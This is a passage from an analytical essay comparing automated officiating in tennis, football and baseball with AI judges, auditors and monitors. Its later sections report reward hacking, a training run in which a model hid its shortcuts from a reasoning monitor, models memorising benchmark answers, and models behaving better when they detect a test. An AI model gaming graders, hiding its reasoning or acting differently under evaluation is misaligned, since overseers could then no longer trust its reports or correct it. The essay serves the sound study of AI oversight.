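Two days later the system failed in a different way. Taylor Fritz began to serve against Karen Khachanov while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court, so the software did not register the start of the point. It then classified a later shot as a serve and called a "fault" mid-rally, although the ball had landed in. The umpire had the point replayed. Khachanov said he preferred line judges and that it was sometimes "scary to let machines do what they want", according to RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025).

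For 2026, Wimbledon introduced video review of umpires' judgements on six courts. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* gives examples of reviewable decisions, but they don't include a line call that the tracker missed. Scoreboards also began to display "out" and "fault" because spectators had struggled to hear the recorded voice. This makes calls easier to notice, but it doesn't help people notice a missing call, because the scoreboard shows neither word whether the ball is good or the system is off.

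The system failed again on 24 June 2026, before the main tournament, when a power cut hit the qualifying event in Roehampton. Organisers suspended play on every court for more than an hour. Herman reported for Reuters that problems with the system had already affected play that Monday. New Zealand's Lulu Sun was facing a set point when the umpire stopped her match. According to tennis.kiwi's *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying* (2026), she saved it after the break and thought the interruption had helped her because her opponent had been playing better, but she still lost the set and the match.

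Stopping play was fairer than what happened on Centre Court, because everybody knew the machine was off and nobody lost a point to a missed call. But it also showed how little human backup was left. The line judges were gone, and one umpire can make an occasional call when the machine misses it but can hardly watch every line for a whole match.

### A goal that seven cameras missed

Football's goal-line technology had a similar problem with missing signals. The system signals the referee's watch when the ball crosses the line, and the referee assumes there is no goal if no signal arrives.

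On 17 June 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own line. The referee, Michael Oliver, received no signal from the goal-line system and let play continue. Hawk-Eye, its supplier, apologised that night and said that the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras around the goal, to a degree it had never seen in more than 9,000 matches.

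The sensors had failed, but the VAR, a human official, could have corrected the mistake. The VAR had television pictures and was allowed to check whether a goal had been scored. PGMO, the English refereeing body, said that the VAR had not intervened because the referee had received no signal and the situation was unique. The VAR was therefore relying on the device that needed checking, which is understandable because the system had been so reliable that the lack of a signal seemed good evidence that there was no goal.

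The match finished 0–0, and Villa avoided relegation that season by one point. If they had lost that match 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, Bournemouth would have survived instead.

### "Check complete"

In Tottenham's match against Liverpool on 30 September 2023, the officials reached the wrong decision despite a correct video check. Luis Díaz scored for Liverpool, but the assistant referee flagged for offside. The video assistant referee, Darren England, found that Díaz was onside. But he mistakenly thought the referee, Simon Hooper, had given the goal, so he told him that the check was complete. Hooper took this to mean that the offside decision was right, and Tottenham restarted play with a free kick.

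The replay operator noticed the mistake within seconds and asked whether the officials were happy with the decision. Another official told them to delay the game. But football's rules did not allow a review of the goal once play had restarted. England replied that he could do nothing, and Liverpool lost 2–1.

The people who had noticed the mistake either had no authority to stop the match or believed the rules prevented them from doing so. The restriction exists because, if officials could go back to any earlier incident, no goal would be final and teams would press them to reopen old decisions. But here the officials had already decided that Díaz was onside and only had to pass this on. A narrow exception for wrongly relayed decisions would have let them correct the mistake without giving referees a general power to change their minds.

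PGMO admitted a "significant human error" the same evening and released the officials' audio three days later. It also required the VAR to confirm the outcome with the assistant VAR before giving it to the referee. The new requirement was a good fix because it directly addressed the ambiguity of "check complete", which could mean that a goal stood or that it didn't, depending on what the listener thought the original decision had been.

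### Umpires who blamed the machine

On 14 April 2024, about three weeks after Korea's baseball league began using an automated strike zone, umpires lied about one of its calls. In a game between the Samsung Lions and the NC Dinos, the machine called a pitch a strike, but the plate umpire, Moon Seung-hoon, announced a ball. NC's manager saw the strike on a dugout tablet, which showed calls with a delay, and protested a few pitches later.

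The umpires gathered to discuss it. A television microphone picked up the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, telling Moon to say he had heard "ball" through his earpiece and that this was their only way out. Lee then told the crowd that the earpiece had relayed a ball although the monitor showed a strike. He added that the count would stand because NC had not appealed before the next pitch.

Moon's mistake may have been honest, but Lee blamed the machine for it. Korean umpires had no power to overrule the machine, but because only they could hear its calls immediately, they could in practice replace a call by announcing a different one. The third-base umpire also wore an earpiece and could have corrected Moon at once. Without the tablet and the microphone, the umpires might well have got away with blaming the machine.

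Within a week the league had dismissed Lee and suspended Moon and the third-base umpire, Choo Pyeong-ho, for three months without pay. It also decided to give both dugouts the same audio feed as the umpires. The punishments may deter other umpires from lying, but the audio feed is probably the more valuable change, because with it the league no longer depends on umpires to report the machine's calls honestly.

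### The case for letting officials overrule

The machines and people in these cases were good at different things. A tracker can usually detect that a ball missed a line by three millimetres, which nobody can see reliably. But when a tracker is switched off, or mistakes a rally shot for a serve, almost anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong. Pavlyuchenkova thought an umpire should take the initiative in such cases. Fritz asked why there was an umpire at all "if he's not going to call the ball".

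An override can still do more harm than good, even if the official notices nearly every serious failure. Let f be the share of calls on which the machine fails badly, h the share of those failures that the official corrects, and w the share of the machine's good calls that the official wrongly reverses. Letting the official overrule the machine reduces the number of mistakes only if

fh > (1 − f)w

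When the machine rarely fails, an umpire with the power to overrule it can add more mistakes than they remove, even if they seldom reverse a good call. Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine fails badly once in 10,000 calls, and that an umpire corrects nine failures in ten but wrongly reverses one good call in 1,000. In 100,000 calls, the umpire would correct nine mistakes and make about 100 new ones.

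The answer changes if umpires may intervene only when they are certain. If w fell to one in 100,000 and h stayed the same, umpires would correct nine mistakes for each one they added. Tennis already lets umpires overrule line judges only for clear mistakes. The *Grand Slam Rulebook* requires them to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and to have seen a space between the ball and the line before changing a "good" call to "out". They may never overrule a call in response to a player's protest. Tournaments could apply the same conditions to overruling the machine.

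Such a rule would probably not satisfy players on clay, who want the umpire to inspect a mark after they complain. These inspections take time and often require a close judgement, so they are more likely to add mistakes. After Hawk-Eye contradicted the umpire's reading of the mark on Casper Ruud's set point at the 2026 French Open, the former champion Jim Courier asked why the tournament did not use electronic calling, The Independent reported. The tracker could have been wrong about a shot that close, but if it is usually better than the umpire at close calls, overrides are least useful on those calls.

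### Favour and lost habits

Giving officials discretion also gives players a reason to suspect favouritism. Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth that he had taken the game away from her, and suggested that he had ruled as he did because Kartal was local. She had no evidence of this, and he may just have been unsure. Kartal defended him and thought a replay was the fairest solution. But Pavlyuchenkova could hardly have accused a tracker of favouritism if it had called the ball. Officials can also be biased in fact. Researchers have found home bias in football referees, and Korean umpires used to be lenient towards whoever was behind in the count.

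A replay can heavily favour one player, even though the umpire doesn't have to decide who won the point. If Kartal's shot was out, Pavlyuchenkova had already won the game, and the replay gave Kartal another chance to save it. The replay in Fritz's match was easier to justify because the false call had interrupted a rally that either player might still have won.

Officials may also lose the habit of intervening. Cho found that baseball's minor-league umpires became less accurate after working with full automation. Lack of skill was probably not Helwerth's main problem, though, since he had called two balls unaided a few minutes earlier. Pavlyuchenkova thought he was "scared to take such a big decision". The VAR at Villa Park had clear pictures but did not use them. In both cases, an official with the authority to act waited for the machine or treated the lack of a signal as a ruling. Two incidents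 can't establish how common this is, and nobody hears about the failures that officials quietly correct. But they suggest that writing an override into the rules isn't enough, and that officials also need to practise using it and to know that their employers will support them if they do.

### Whether disclosure and repair restored trust

A glaring failure need not ruin a machine's reputation. More than five years after the missed goal at Villa Park, nearly all the fans in the Football Supporters' Association's survey still wanted to keep goal-line technology. Hawk-Eye's prompt explanation may have helped, as may the thousands of matches in which the system worked. The technology failed again in 2022, when it missed a goal for Huddersfield against Blackpool in a division that had no VAR to check it.

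Korean fans were also forgiving. In the league's survey about the 2024 season, they rated the automated zone above the other new rules, even though the umpires' lie had been one of the biggest stories of its first month. The league had disclosed the lie and punished it severely. But the scandal may not have damaged trust in the machine, because the machine had made the right call and the umpires had misreported it.

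VAR is a less encouraging case. PGMO released the audio of the officials' mistake over Díaz's goal and changed the procedure that had caused it. VARs made fewer errors the next season, but by 2026 regular viewers' opinion of VAR had barely improved. The audio may have reassured some people that PGMO was not hiding anything, and convinced others that the video room was as chaotic as they had feared.

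None of these surveys asked the same people about a system just before and just after it failed, so they can't isolate the effect of an apology or a repair. The evidence from Wimbledon is weaker, because it comes from what a few players told reporters. Emma Raducanu and Belinda Bencic doubted the calls before anybody switched the tracking off, and Khachanov doubted them after the club had announced its repair. He mentioned the "fault" called mid-rally, but he also complained about several close calls where he wasn't sure the ball had touched the line, a problem that removing a switch could not fix. Korean players were still making a similar complaint about differences between stadiums in 2026, two years after the league had punished its umpires.

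## How AI systems judge other AI systems, and how well

Most of an AI overseer's judgments are more like scoring a gymnastics routine than making a line call. Whether an answer is helpful, or code is good enough to use, depends partly on a standard that somebody has to choose. Researchers therefore usually test AI overseers by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts, who don't always agree with each other.

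*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice of having one language model judge another's answers to Zheng and colleagues (2023). Automated auditors and monitors build on the same idea.

### A judge, an auditor and a monitor

*LexRubric* (2026) is a set of open-ended legal tasks with written criteria for a good answer. An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads another model's answer and scores it on each criterion. Researchers can then rank models without asking a lawyer to read every answer.

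The AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool that audits AI models automatically, in October 2025. A researcher gives it a short instruction about what to test, such as whether a model will deceive people. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. Another model scores the transcript for bad behaviour.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested AI systems that check research papers, because AI can now write whole papers evaluating government policies. These systems do much the same job as a monitor that watches an AI agent, since both have to find a few problems in a large amount of mostly acceptable work. A monitor that watches an agent live has less time, because it must flag a dangerous action before the action does harm.

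### One verdict, step by step

Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. Human experts had already picked the better answer in each pair or called a tie.

Somebody first has to write the criteria for judging a pair of answers, for example that the better answer is the more accurate and helpful one. A program combines these with the question and the two answers, labelled A and B, to prompt the judge for a verdict. Norman and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. The program extracts the verdict from the reply. In some runs it also repeats the prompt with the answers swapped, because a judge that picks A both times is responding to position rather than content. The researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with the experts'.

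The simplest comparison is the share of verdicts that match. But two people who were both guessing would sometimes match too, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best judge on MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

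Norman and colleagues treat gaps like this between raw agreement and kappa as evidence that raw agreement overstates how well AI judges perform. It does, but chance agreement can't explain most of this gap. If A, B and tie were equally common, two guessers would match a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while the reported kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges were fairly good at picking a clear winner but much worse at recognising ties.

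### Agreement with experts

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria without using any human verdicts made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two small AI judges gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of a human panel. Consistency is easy to measure because it doesn't require comparing scores with a ground truth, but without that comparison it can't show that a judge is right.

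AI judges can do much better when a question has a correct answer. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Six of their 21 judges show the range of performance.

| Judge | Kappa with experts' preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
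| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The judges' scores vary widely on correctness but only slightly on preferences, perhaps because experts' tastes differ and no judge can match them all. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it for its agreement with people's preferences would have a poor checker of mathematics. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

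Law is a useful test because its experts are used to marking written answers. In *LexRubric*, three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 of the tasks, and the AI judge agreed with them on 79% of individual scores, with a kappa of 0.59. That is decent agreement, but about one score in five differed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found substantial noise when strong models checked detailed criteria for research and coding agents. Checking several criteria at once was cheaper but less accurate.

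*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, found that an AI judge's average marks were almost identical to those of blind human reviewers, who often disagreed widely about an answer. The study also tested whether a judge could stand in for an expert. GPT-5.4-mini passed for answers written by people but failed for answers written by AI. The correlation between its marks and the expert's for getting the right result was 0.76 on the human answers and 0.62 on the AI answers. The study had few reviewers, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, a judge that developers have checked only on human writing may be less reliable on AI writing, which is mostly what an AI overseer would judge.

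*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that AI judges can also agree too much. Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 Thai bar exam essay answers. They largely agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but nearly all the AI judges adopted the majority's. A developer who picks the judge that best matches a human panel would probably not notice that the minority reading was missing.

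The direction of a judge's mistakes matters too, as it does for tennis umpires. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a model's answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. It would therefore have reported that 62% of the answers were correct, when people put the figure at 72%. A judge this strict is a reasonable choice for catching bad answers, but a poor one for deciding whether a model has reached a required score.

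### Order, length and familiar answers

If a judge sees every pair in both orders and has no preference for either position, the first answer should win half the time. Across the two orders, one position won about 69% of verdicts from Qwen 3 8B and 62% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet when Norman and colleagues asked the same question again, both judges nearly always gave the same verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no order bias. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same, which doubles the number of queries.

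Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers, a well-known fault of early AI judges. None of the 21 judges showed a correlation above 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict, though this test used only one set of criteria.

Favouritism is harder to remove. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that AI judges can recognise and prefer their own output, and that later research has linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. Using a different company's model as the judge may therefore not be enough to prevent favouritism.

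In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers measured each model's accuracy by marking its multiple-choice answers against a key. The judges marked the free-form answers without a key.

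Goel and colleagues also needed to measure how similar each model was to each judge. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models often agree even if they have nothing else in common. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. The researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance, much as kappa does, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

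All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Some of the difference was deserved, since better models also tended to resemble the judges. But the correlation between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy, was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%.

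### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge that favours answers similar to its own will also tend to miss the errors it would have made itself. These correlated errors, which the overseer shares with the system it oversees, are especially dangerous because neither system catches them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Newer evidence points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared three strong judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two judges each err with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

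P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each of two judges is wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the figure is 4.8%, over seven times as high. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. A model from one company would then be a weak check on a model from another, at least for mistakes of this kind.

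Some of this correlation may come from wrong answer labels in the benchmark, since every good judge will disagree with a wrong label and appear to share a mistake. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the labels and found little effect on the correlation, but the ten judges they tested were weaker and were wrong more than a third of the time. A few bad labels would matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

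Developers often try to reduce error by having several judges vote. Shared mistakes limit how much this helps. A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel of n is worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the three strong judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and Hossain and colleagues' ten weaker judges were equivalent to 3.5. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, so adding different judges helps only if they are also accurate enough.

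*SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel did no better than its best member. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a developer needs trusted human labels to find out which judge is best. Without those labels, using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking a bad judge.

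Kohli had nine AI judges decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimous and wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli had deliberately included many sentences on which people were divided, so some of the answers counted as wrong were minority opinions. Even so, groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, about twice as many as the AI judges.

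### What auditors and monitors catch

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the share of known errors in research papers that AI verifiers found. The best verifier found about 30% in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, a verifier based on OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Finding half of the errors cost about one ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

The 99% figure comes from test papers with one error each and measures recall, the share of errors that a verifier finds. A verifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall and be useless. False alarms are a bigger problem for a live monitor, since nearly everything an agent does is harmless. As an invented example, suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 999 false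 alarms. Only about one flag in 11 would be correct, and the people checking the flags might well stop taking them seriously.

Recall is harder to measure for an automated auditor, because nobody has a complete list of what a model might do wrong. In Petri's first release, Anthropic used it to test 14 models with 111 instructions and reported that the tests drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. These results show that the models would behave badly in the situations Petri invented, but they provide little evidence of how often the models do so in ordinary use or how much Petri missed.

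A model may also behave better if it can tell a situation is artificial, which would make a clean report misleading. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Petri in its research. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026), Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, in May 2026.

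### Tests that rejected correct code

An automated grader can change the standard it is meant to enforce even if it contains no AI. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a widely used measure of how well models write software. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives the code and a description of an issue, and a program then runs tests on the model's changes. The model can't see the tests, and its changes must pass all of them.

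The written rule in SWE-bench Verified was to fix the problem described, but models were graded on whether they passed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the tests did not reliably enforce that rule. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions.

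In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but gave the function another name would fail. Another problem's description covered only one fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests also checked two others.

OpenAI had chosen problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500. But the flawed problems in that sample make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

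Some models could pass even the unfair tests because they had seen the answers in training. To investigate, OpenAI used GPT-5 as an automated auditor, giving it each problem's original fix and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model labelled the results. An auditor that knows the answer can easily give it away in its questions, so another judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled the exact change when given only a problem's ID.

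The benchmark could therefore fail a model that had solved a problem and pass one that had memorised it. A batter can look up baseball's strike zone, but a model can't see the software tests used to judge its code. Hiding the tests prevents a model from writing code that satisfies them and does little else, but it also means that a bad test can go unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

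This second audit also tested how well AI reads other models' work. An automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, including records of models' attempts, and flagged 286. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers looked at each of the same 286 tasks and counted 249 as broken. The agents and the researcher missed at least 49 of the tasks that the engineers thought were broken, or about a fifth. They were especially likely to miss tests that checked too little. Both counts may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

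Leading models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If every broken task had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests checked too little or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes any hidden requirements the tests assume. Outsiders could then see the rule the tests actually apply. But future models could learn the published requirements in training, so an open benchmark might not stay useful.

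### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The coding company Cognition tried to build a better standard by asking the people who maintain 36 open-source software projects to write criteria for changes they would merge into their own code. These maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). A change that fails any of the criteria designated as blockers scores zero. The other criteria count toward a weighted score.

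Ordinary tests check whether the code works. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, an AI system adapts the tests to fit it, which addresses the "get_annotation" problem. A judge model reads the change for qualities that tests can't check, such as whether it follows the project's style. Lu and colleagues also test their own criteria by writing a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes, and a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. They report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, though Cognition made that comparison itself.

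The maintainers' standard can be strict. One task is to write a single function that prints warnings throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would have seen the same text either way. But the solution scored zero because a blocker required the whole warning to go through the new function, in case somebody later changed where that function sends its output.

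FrontierCode therefore deliberately includes unstated requirements too. Cognition argues that a competent contributor could infer them from the instructions and the existing code, whereas nobody could have inferred the name "get_annotation". The distinction is fair, but outsiders can't easily check how well each task fits it, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't learn them.

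Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard again in October, with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in the original. Some of those originals might fail the new criteria even though a maintainer merged them, in which case the benchmark is now somewhat stricter than its question implies.

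Cognition also sells a model that it grades this way. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on the previous version of FrontierCode. On the new version, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and dropped from third to sixth of the eight models listed. Claude Opus 5.5, which led on both versions, fell less, from 54.6% to 45.5%. The older score may have made SWE-2 look closer to the best models than it was, though Cognition evidently didn't design the new version to favor its own product.

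## Whether the lessons of sport carry over to AI overseers

Some sports bodies have a conflict of interest like that of a company grading a model it also sells. Korea's baseball league tested its own strike zone, and the French tennis federation trains the line judges it defends. But lessons from sport may not carry over when developers train a model on a judge's scores. Unlike a ball, whose path is set by physics, the model may learn to get high scores without doing good work.

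### What the two settings have in common

Sport and AI oversight both involve far more decisions than people can check carefully. Baseball players leave most umpires' calls unreviewed, and developers can read even less of what their models write. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a sceptical paper on AI judges, accepts that they generally cost less than human labour, but adds that researchers have mostly ignored the longer-term costs and who will bear them.

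In both settings, people can also dispute the standards, and somebody always has a stake in the verdict. A developer wants its model to pass, much as a club wants to be awarded a penalty. A new overseer starts with no authority and has to earn it, as ball tracking did in tennis.

Wang and colleagues chose baseball partly because sport is a small, visible legal system where it is easier to see how rules and technology affect each other. They apply their findings to social media, where the software that removes hate speech in effect sets the rules for users. Some users test what it will take down and find ways around it. Lee and colleagues connect umpires with workers rated by algorithms. One study they cite found that workers who could not tell how a platform scored them either experimented with ways to raise their scores or used the platform less.

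The roles don't match exactly, however. A batter has to abide by a strike call, so it matters whether batters accept the machine. When an AI system audits a model, developers, customers and the public must decide whether to trust the result. Findings about players who lose calls probably apply best to developers whose models fail an audit. The public is in a different position because a model that wrongly passes may harm it.

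### Learning to satisfy the grader

Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. The model then learns whatever earns the reward, which can include tricks such as making a test pass without fixing the bug. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

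An overseer that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. If the suspicious features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, suggesting that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, but Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

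A grader can become less useful even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. Suppose that nine answers in 100 have an obvious fault and one has a subtle fault, and that the grader catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer trains the model to produce each kind of answer in the proportions in which they passed, then does the same again. The grader catches 82% of all faults before training, 50% after the first round and 18% after the second.

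| Rounds of training | Faulty answers per 100 | Share of faults the grader catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 82% |
| One | 2.0 | 50% |
| Two | 1.0 | 18% |

The training removes nine faults in ten, but the grader now misses most of those that remain. A developer who tested the grader only at the start would still believe that it catches 82%. Real training can be worse, since a model may also discover new kinds of subtle fault. Ball trackers don't have this problem, because a camera's error on a ball near the line stays the same however long players have competed under the system.

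Athletes try to fool officials, as when catchers frame pitches or footballers dive. Framing stopped working in Korea once cameras that track only the ball made the calls. An AI judge that reads a model's account of its own work is more like a human umpire than like those cameras. The lesson that still applies is to judge by evidence the contestant can't easily distort. For a coding agent, that might mean checking which files it changed instead of reading its summary. Even this is not foolproof. Some models passed unfair software tests because they had seen the answers in training.

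People also work differently when a machine grades them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran an online experiment in which some workers knew that AI would judge their output and others expected human judges. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but the quality was lower once the researchers controlled for quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, though this did not seem to explain the other differences.

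The workers don't seem to have been fooling the machine, because their work was worse whether people or a language model graded it. They may have taken less care, or guessed wrongly about what an AI evaluator would reward. Either way, the result suggests that people may behave differently when AI takes over the grading. Tennis umpires also changed their calls under machine review, but they didn't become obviously careless. Umpires were corrected in front of a crowd and the online workers were not, so the tennis result may give too favorable a picture of how people respond to AI oversight.

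Gaming may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But after Google's experience, a fall in detected cheating needs a second check, because models that had learned to hide their cheating could produce the same result.

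### Judges that share the model's faults

A camera doesn't lose sight of a curveball for the reasons a batter does, but AI judges are often built much like the models they judge and tend to make some of the same mistakes.

AI judges can mark badly, as a test on a Polish legal exam shows. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had several models answer the exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. They then had another model, GPT-4o, mark the answers, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o marked every answer higher than the human examiners did, barely distinguished the much better answers from the much worse ones, and gave feedback mostly on surface features.

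This test used one old judge and a few answers, and high marks alone don't prove that the judge shared the writers' faults, because it might have been lenient. The stronger evidence is that leading models from different companies tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Human officials also share faults. Umpires in both Korea and America favoured whoever was behind in the count, and asking a second umpire would not have exposed the habit. Researchers found it in tracking data, which did not depend on umpires' judgement. This is a reason to check a judge against something that goes wrong for different reasons. The Korean league did this by firing baseballs at a foam board and measuring the dents. For an AI overseer, a rough equivalent is to test it on faults that people have planted, since the testers know the answers without asking another model.

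In baseball, replacing the umpire with a machine removed shared bias because the machine worked very differently from the umpire. Sport doesn't support the general idea that replacing a person with a machine has this effect. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI judge could increase shared bias, by making the reviewer more like the AI system under review.

### Replays and audits

Anybody can watch a tennis replay, but few people have the time or training to read an automated audit. This seems a serious obstacle to public trust in AI overseers. The evidence from sport makes that less clear, because the animation won over baseball fans without letting them check the tracker.

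AI explanations can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct, but did not help people and AI perform better together. In another study they cite, people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI when the design made them think about the problem for themselves. People might therefore readily accept an audit with a clear summary and a few striking examples, and the greater danger is that they would do so even if the audit was poor.

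Apart from the animation, baseball has the advantage that engineers can test the tracker's accuracy, because the ball had a real position. League officials have said they are 99% confident that the tracker is accurate to within 0.48 inches, according to a newspaper report that Wang and colleagues cite, though few fans may know the figure. It is harder to give such a figure for an automated auditor that looks for deception, because nobody knows how much deception there was to find.

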